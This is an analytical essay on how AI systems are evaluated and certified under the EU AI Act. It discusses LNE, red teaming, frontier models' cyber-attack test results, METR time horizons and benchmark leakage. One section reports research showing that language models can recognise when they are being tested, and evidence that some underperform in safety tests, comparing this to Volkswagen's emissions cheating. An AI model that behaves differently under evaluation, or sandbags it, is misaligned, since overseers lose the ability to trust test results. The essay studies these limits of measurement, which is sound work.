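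In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators justified trusting providers by observing that existing certifiers' experience was in product safety. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems later, taking account of whether notified bodies have the capacity. This is a fair answer to Avrin in the short run. If the law required independent tests before there were enough competent testers, companies would wait in long queues or pay for approvals given without proper testing.

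Even a notified body mostly audits. Under Annex VII, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for further tests, but has to run its own only when the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Third-party assessment under the Act is therefore closer to LNE's certificate than to the ROSE trials.

### Dates, standards and assessors in late 2026

The original dates were August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in products. In the Omnibus, the European Union blamed the postponement on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. It also clarified a generous exemption, under which a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without new certification as long as the design stays unchanged.

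The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the next deadline as August 2025, while a working paper from the Council of the European Union gives August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates. EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

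CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as setting requirements for an organisation's quality management system. Europe has therefore started with the process, as LNE did. A provider can now use a harmonised standard to show that it manages its work properly, but there is none it can use to show that its system is accurate enough. If the duties applied today, makers of face recognition systems would need a notified body because they would have no full set of standards to apply.

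The delay has also revived the cost objection. The European Union admitted that compliance was a heavier burden than expected and extended simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. But the EU attributed part of the extra burden to the missing standards. If that is right, agreed ways of measuring accuracy would make compliance cheaper, which supports Avrin's case.

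On the page that describes its AI services, LNE does not claim to be a notified body under the Act. It offers to document a system so as to "facilitate its validation with a notified body", which suggests that another organisation would do the validating. Avrin told the Paris hearing in 2024 that France still had to organise its notified bodies. Anyone who needs a legally valid assessment can check whether LNE is designated in NANDO, the Commission's public register, rather than rely on its reputation.

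LNE's subsidiary GMED is a notified body for medical devices. The Omnibus lets such bodies assess the AI in these devices, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for these devices begin, so the bodies will also need to be designated under the AI Act.

### Medical AI and the absent radiologist

According to Ville de Paris, Avrin also told the Paris hearing that the EU's conformity assessment proceeds as if there were no human in the loop. He said that an AI system that spots cancers or fractures has to show that it performs well enough to work in complete autonomy, even if its manufacturer designed it to ask a radiologist for approval.

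The Medical Device Regulation contains no such rule. Article 61 requires manufacturers to confirm safety and performance "under the normal conditions of the intended use of the device". If the intended use includes a radiologist who makes the final decision, the normal conditions include that radiologist too. Annex I requires manufacturers to consider the training and likely errors of users, and Annex VIII has a classification rule for software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the machine. That article was not yet law when Avrin spoke, and it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

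Avrin may have had real provisions in mind. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation obliges manufacturers to reduce risks through safe design before relying on warnings and training, so the presence of a radiologist is a poor excuse for a weak detector. EU guidance on medical software also asks for evidence that the software produces accurate output from its input. Manufacturers can gather this evidence by running the software alone, but that does not mean the software is required to be fit to work without a radiologist.

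A hospital needs both kinds of test. Suppose the software misses 10% of tumours and the radiologist misses 15%. If their errors are independent and either can flag a tumour, together they miss only 1.5%. If the radiologist accepts whatever the software reports, together they miss 10%. Only a trial with radiologists can show which figure is closer to the truth. Avrin gave a reason for such trials when he cited studies in which GPT-4 made better diagnoses alone than with a human, though he advised caution about these studies.

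### Who pays the evaluator

LNE earns money from activities that Avrin recommends. It sells tests, its own process certificate, and certificates for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It also advises companies on the AI Act, and its *Intelligence artificielle* advertises a one-day course that covers LNE's certification standard. LNE's March 2024 sales brochure, *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, promises certified companies effective marketing arguments. LNE belongs to the European committee that drafts the AI standards and describes itself as the only organisation in France that offers both testing and certification of AI.

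The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, who would like to be hired again. This doesn't make any particular LNE result wrong, but it is a conflict of interest. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this arrangement among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

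LNE has some protection against this pressure because it is a public establishment with no private shareholders, and its contract with the state includes public-service missions. But it still has to earn most of its income itself. A second safeguard is accreditation, which in France is done by Cofrac, which checks laboratories and certifiers against international standards of competence and impartiality. LNE's brochure cites its experience of auditing under other schemes but mentions no accreditation for the AI process certificate.

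Article 31 of the AI Act bars notified bodies from any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The international standard for bodies that certify management systems also forbids them to offer consultancy on such systems, though they may give general training. According to LNE's *ISO 42001 certification*, the laboratory can issue the certificate and also help a company prepare for it. LNE may explain ISO 42001 to a class, but it may not tell a client how to fix its own procedures and then certify them. The certificate does not show a buyer which kind of help LNE gave.

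No rule of this kind reproduces the remedy that worked in Gujarat. Avrin asks for evaluators to be independent of developers but says little about the fees developers pay them. His argument would be stronger if he proposed that a regulator assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a common levy.

### Who chooses the metrics

Avrin told the Paris hearing about plans for an "Olympic Games of AI", a French challenge in which the world's best teams would take part in evaluation campaigns over several years. According to Ville de Paris, he said France should keep control of the metrics and protocols so that evaluations conform to French and European values, and not let actors from outside Europe impose theirs. He added that the campaigns would show what competitors could do and help domestic companies catch up.

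Choosing a metric involves values, as with ROSE's error weights. Avrin complained that American image generators produce Victorian architecture rather than Haussmann's Paris when asked for buildings. French buyers may reasonably want to know how well a model handles their language and surroundings, and an American laboratory may never write a test for that.

Once the evaluators have fixed a metric, though, anyone who applies it should get the same result. If a laboratory in Tokyo follows the published protocol and reproduces the scores, the French host probably hasn't biased the measurement. But a host that wants its own companies to catch up could still choose tasks they are good at, and the laboratory in Tokyo would get the same ranking.

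European standards spread the choice among more people. National delegations take part in the drafting, and the European Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before it gains legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*. The European Ombudsman has nevertheless questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is, and the Council of the European Union mentions a special task group set up to include more of the people concerned. A laboratory or a large company can pay an engineer to attend years of committee meetings, but a patients' association usually can't, even though its members would be affected by a badly weighted measure of missed tumours.

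## Whether the approach works for general-purpose AI models

Avrin developed his method on systems that do one job, such as finding pedestrians or destroying weeds. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, can write a contract, a sonnet or a computer virus. The British government had begun testing such models quite differently, and Avrin compared the two methods at the Paris hearing on 28 May 2024.

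### Reproducing a result and breaking a system

According to Ville de Paris, Avrin called the classic approach to evaluating AI "metrological" because it tries to make experiments reproducible. He said the British approach resembles security testing, in which someone spends five days trying to crack a system and gets it to produce, say, a computer virus. He found this useful for identifying the limits of what a system will do.

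The transcriber wrote that the British approach was "rectiligne", French for "in a straight line", which makes no sense here. Avrin probably said "red teaming", which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, as an attacker would. His example fits that reading, and the transcriber seems to have misheard other English terms too, including the security term "pen testing", which was written as "open testing".

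Avrin criticized the British initiative more than the method. Britain had hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023 and founded an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. He said politics and marketing played a large part in this, and that Europe had been working on AI evaluation for years. He ranked LNE, his former employer, as probably second in the world.

A metrologist estimates how often a system fails under stated conditions, while a red team tests whether a particular failure is possible at all. A single successful attack proves that it is. Five days without one are only weak evidence that it isn't, because a better attacker might succeed with more time.

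### Existential risk and open models

Avrin also warned the hearing about "Anglo-Saxon" analysis of existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He said its proponents exaggerated the risk to stop the spread of open-source models, which anyone can download, and so keep control of the technology and its profits. He thought chemical weapons were perhaps not the most immediate danger, whereas disinformation was already happening everywhere. He added that people who wanted a very strict AI Act believed they were resisting American influence but had imported their arguments from America. Asma Mhalla, a political scientist at the same hearing, called existential risk a Silicon Valley narrative that helps companies raise money.

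This suspicion makes economic sense. A company that sells access to a closed model gains if the law makes it hard for rivals to give theirs away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most capable models. The evidence on weapons also favoured Avrin when he spoke. In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had compared teams planning a biological attack with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were.

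But a claim can be true even if someone profits from it, and the French state had its own interests. At the hearing, Avrin praised Mistral, a Paris company that gives some of its models away. Some of the best-known warnings came from people with no model to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Meta, the most prominent supporter of open models at the time, was American. The claim that the arguments were imported also applies to only part of the AI Act. The Commission based its 2021 proposal on European product-safety law, and legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models later. Under those rules, open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

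The evidence has since moved against Avrin, most clearly on cyberattacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help. As recently as April 2026, the institute had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended one. In biology, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, published in April 2025, about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialisms. This is weaker evidence than the cyber result, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one.

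None of this shows that AI threatens human survival, so it does not refute what Avrin said about existential risk in the strict sense. But it is hard to reconcile with treating misuse by attackers as a distant problem, and it strengthens the case against releasing the most capable models openly. The institute tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

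### Why a general model is harder to measure

The organisers of ROSE knew their robots would encounter maize, beans and weeds. A language model has no such fixed operating domain, because its users can type anything in any language and connect it to almost any software. An evaluator therefore has no defined set of conditions from which to draw a representative sample.

The result also depends on how much help the evaluator gives the model. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the simulated network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the institute cautioned that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger text budget or different prompting. A model's failure on a test may therefore only show that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

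Test questions can also leak into the training data accidentally, because developers train their models on much of the public internet. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs of this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They studied SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models repair real faults in open-source software. The researchers gave models only the written description of a fault and asked which file contained it. The best model was right 76% of the time on the benchmark, but no model exceeded 53% on projects outside it. Some descriptions reveal the file, which could explain a score of 53%, but the 23-point gap suggests that the models remembered the benchmark's projects.

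Fresh test questions reduce the problem of leakage. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Leakage or harder flaws could explain the difference, but either way a buyer learns more from the second score.

Even a secret test may not measure the quality it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and many were meant to measure loosely defined qualities such as reasoning. If a test of "reasoning" consists of school word problems, a model can fail it by misreading the question or adding incorrectly. Avrin had encountered the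 same difficulty with explainability.

The last problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015 American regulators found that the cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. The readings were repeatable, and any laboratory following the official procedure could reproduce them, but they were useless as a guide to emissions on the road.

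A language model can do this without being programmed to, because test prompts are often recognizable as tests. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

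Those results show that models can recognise a test when asked, but not that they behave differently in one. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the latest International AI Safety Report cites evidence of some models underperforming in safety tests. Repeating a test won't reveal such underperformance if the model recognises the test every time. European regulators responded to the diesel scandal with tests on real roads, and the nearest equivalent for language models is to build tests from real conversations.

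### Counting successful attacks

The British institute's work on the Astra models combines the two approaches that Avrin contrasted. Its test network, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier test networks the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but in Zero Energy the models had to find their own, as a real attacker would.

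The institute then repeated the attack and counted the results (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Repeating the test makes it possible to estimate how reliable the result is. The driving-test calculation applies here too. Solving *p*¹² = 0.05, where *p* is the chance of success on each independent run, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is about 76%, so the success counts don't show which model is more reliable, but the newer one was much faster and cheaper. The headline figures of five hours and $50 came from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Its median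 run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

Interpreting the counts requires knowing the test conditions. Thesis9 explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and that it was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. In Avrin's terms, the starting position was an influencing factor that the testers had failed to control. They plan to vary it next time, with one test starting outside the network and another inside. They also cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than the network that a model first beat in April, so the speed of progress between the two remains a matter of judgement.

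Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found a similar jump with a different test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the British finding, though neither tester repeated the other's experiment.

The British institute also reports uncertainty, which the ROSE organisers left out. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) relays scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview on the institute's hardest individual hacking tasks. The headline listed GPT-5.5 as reportedly ahead, but the institute had said the difference was within the margin of error.

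Even after a model's capabilities have been measured, people must judge how much capability is too much. OpenAI's "Critical" category includes any model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The British institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models, but someone still had to judge that Zero Energy was hardened enough to count.

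### Tasks that take people days

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, measures AI models' abilities in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

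One reason is that the reference data takes so much human time to collect. Somebody has to do each task before the evaluators know how long it takes a person, and a single attempt at a 27-hour task fills more than three working days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, and had used rough estimates for tasks that no person completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's scale can still show whether models are improving even if the horizons themselves are wrong.

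The time people need for a task is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

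METR has also added tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The reference for this task is the opinion of a few experts, which raises the problem of "soft" metrology again.

It is also uncertain how well the horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies collected their data in their own ways, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is far too large to treat a time horizon as the length of job that a model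 can take over in an office.

### Article 55 and access to the evidence

Article 55 of the AI Act requires both approaches that Avrin described. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming.

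The requirement for "standardised" protocols is difficult to meet because evaluators still disagree about them. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 offers providers one way to comply in the meantime. Providers that follow it are expected to run valid and reproducible evaluations, and to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, and Article 55 leaves the evaluation to the provider, much as the Act does for most high-risk systems.

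Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential material about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to say what kind of evidence was missing, but no one outside the two organizations can check the evaluation.

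### INESIA and the renamed network

Avrin told the Paris hearing that France would set up a centre of expertise for evaluating advanced AI, probably attached to a new supercomputer. That plan probably became INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, inaugurated on 31 January 2025. According to LNE, the institute brings together LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a state team of experts on digital regulation. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads it with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. Its tasks are to evaluate the performance and reliability of models, secure advanced ones and support regulators.

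INESIA also gave France a place in an international network of AI safety institutes. The network's joint tests are the most substantial published evaluations with French participation, though INESIA's own contribution to them is hard to isolate. In one 2025 exercise, France and eight other members tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as privacy and violent crime. They found that the models' safeguards varied between languages, which supports Avrin's worry about relying on evaluations designed for English.

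In December 2025 this network dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official explanation, that the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics explains the change more fully. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* notes that Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025. That same month the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments can still agree on measurement methods, such as estimating the uncertainty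 of a score, when they disagree about which dangers are real.

The network's February 2026 statement, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, supports this. Members agreed that evaluators should fix their objectives before testing, report their methods so that others can replicate the results, include uncertainty estimates and design tests with real use in mind. Avrin had been asking for much of this since 2021. Members did not agree on what to test first, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm. Avrin and the British had disagreed on similar questions in 2024.

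National interests also remain after the name change. NIST (2026) promised that the American centre would promote "gold-standard measurement science" in the network and advocate for US interests there, much as Avrin wanted France to keep control of its metrics.

In July 2026, the network turned its consensus into more detailed guidance in a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). The document covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. The grader is often another language model, which can grade thousands of answers cheaply and consistently. But its grades need to be checked against human grades, since the members found in their ten-language exercise that the two did not always agree.
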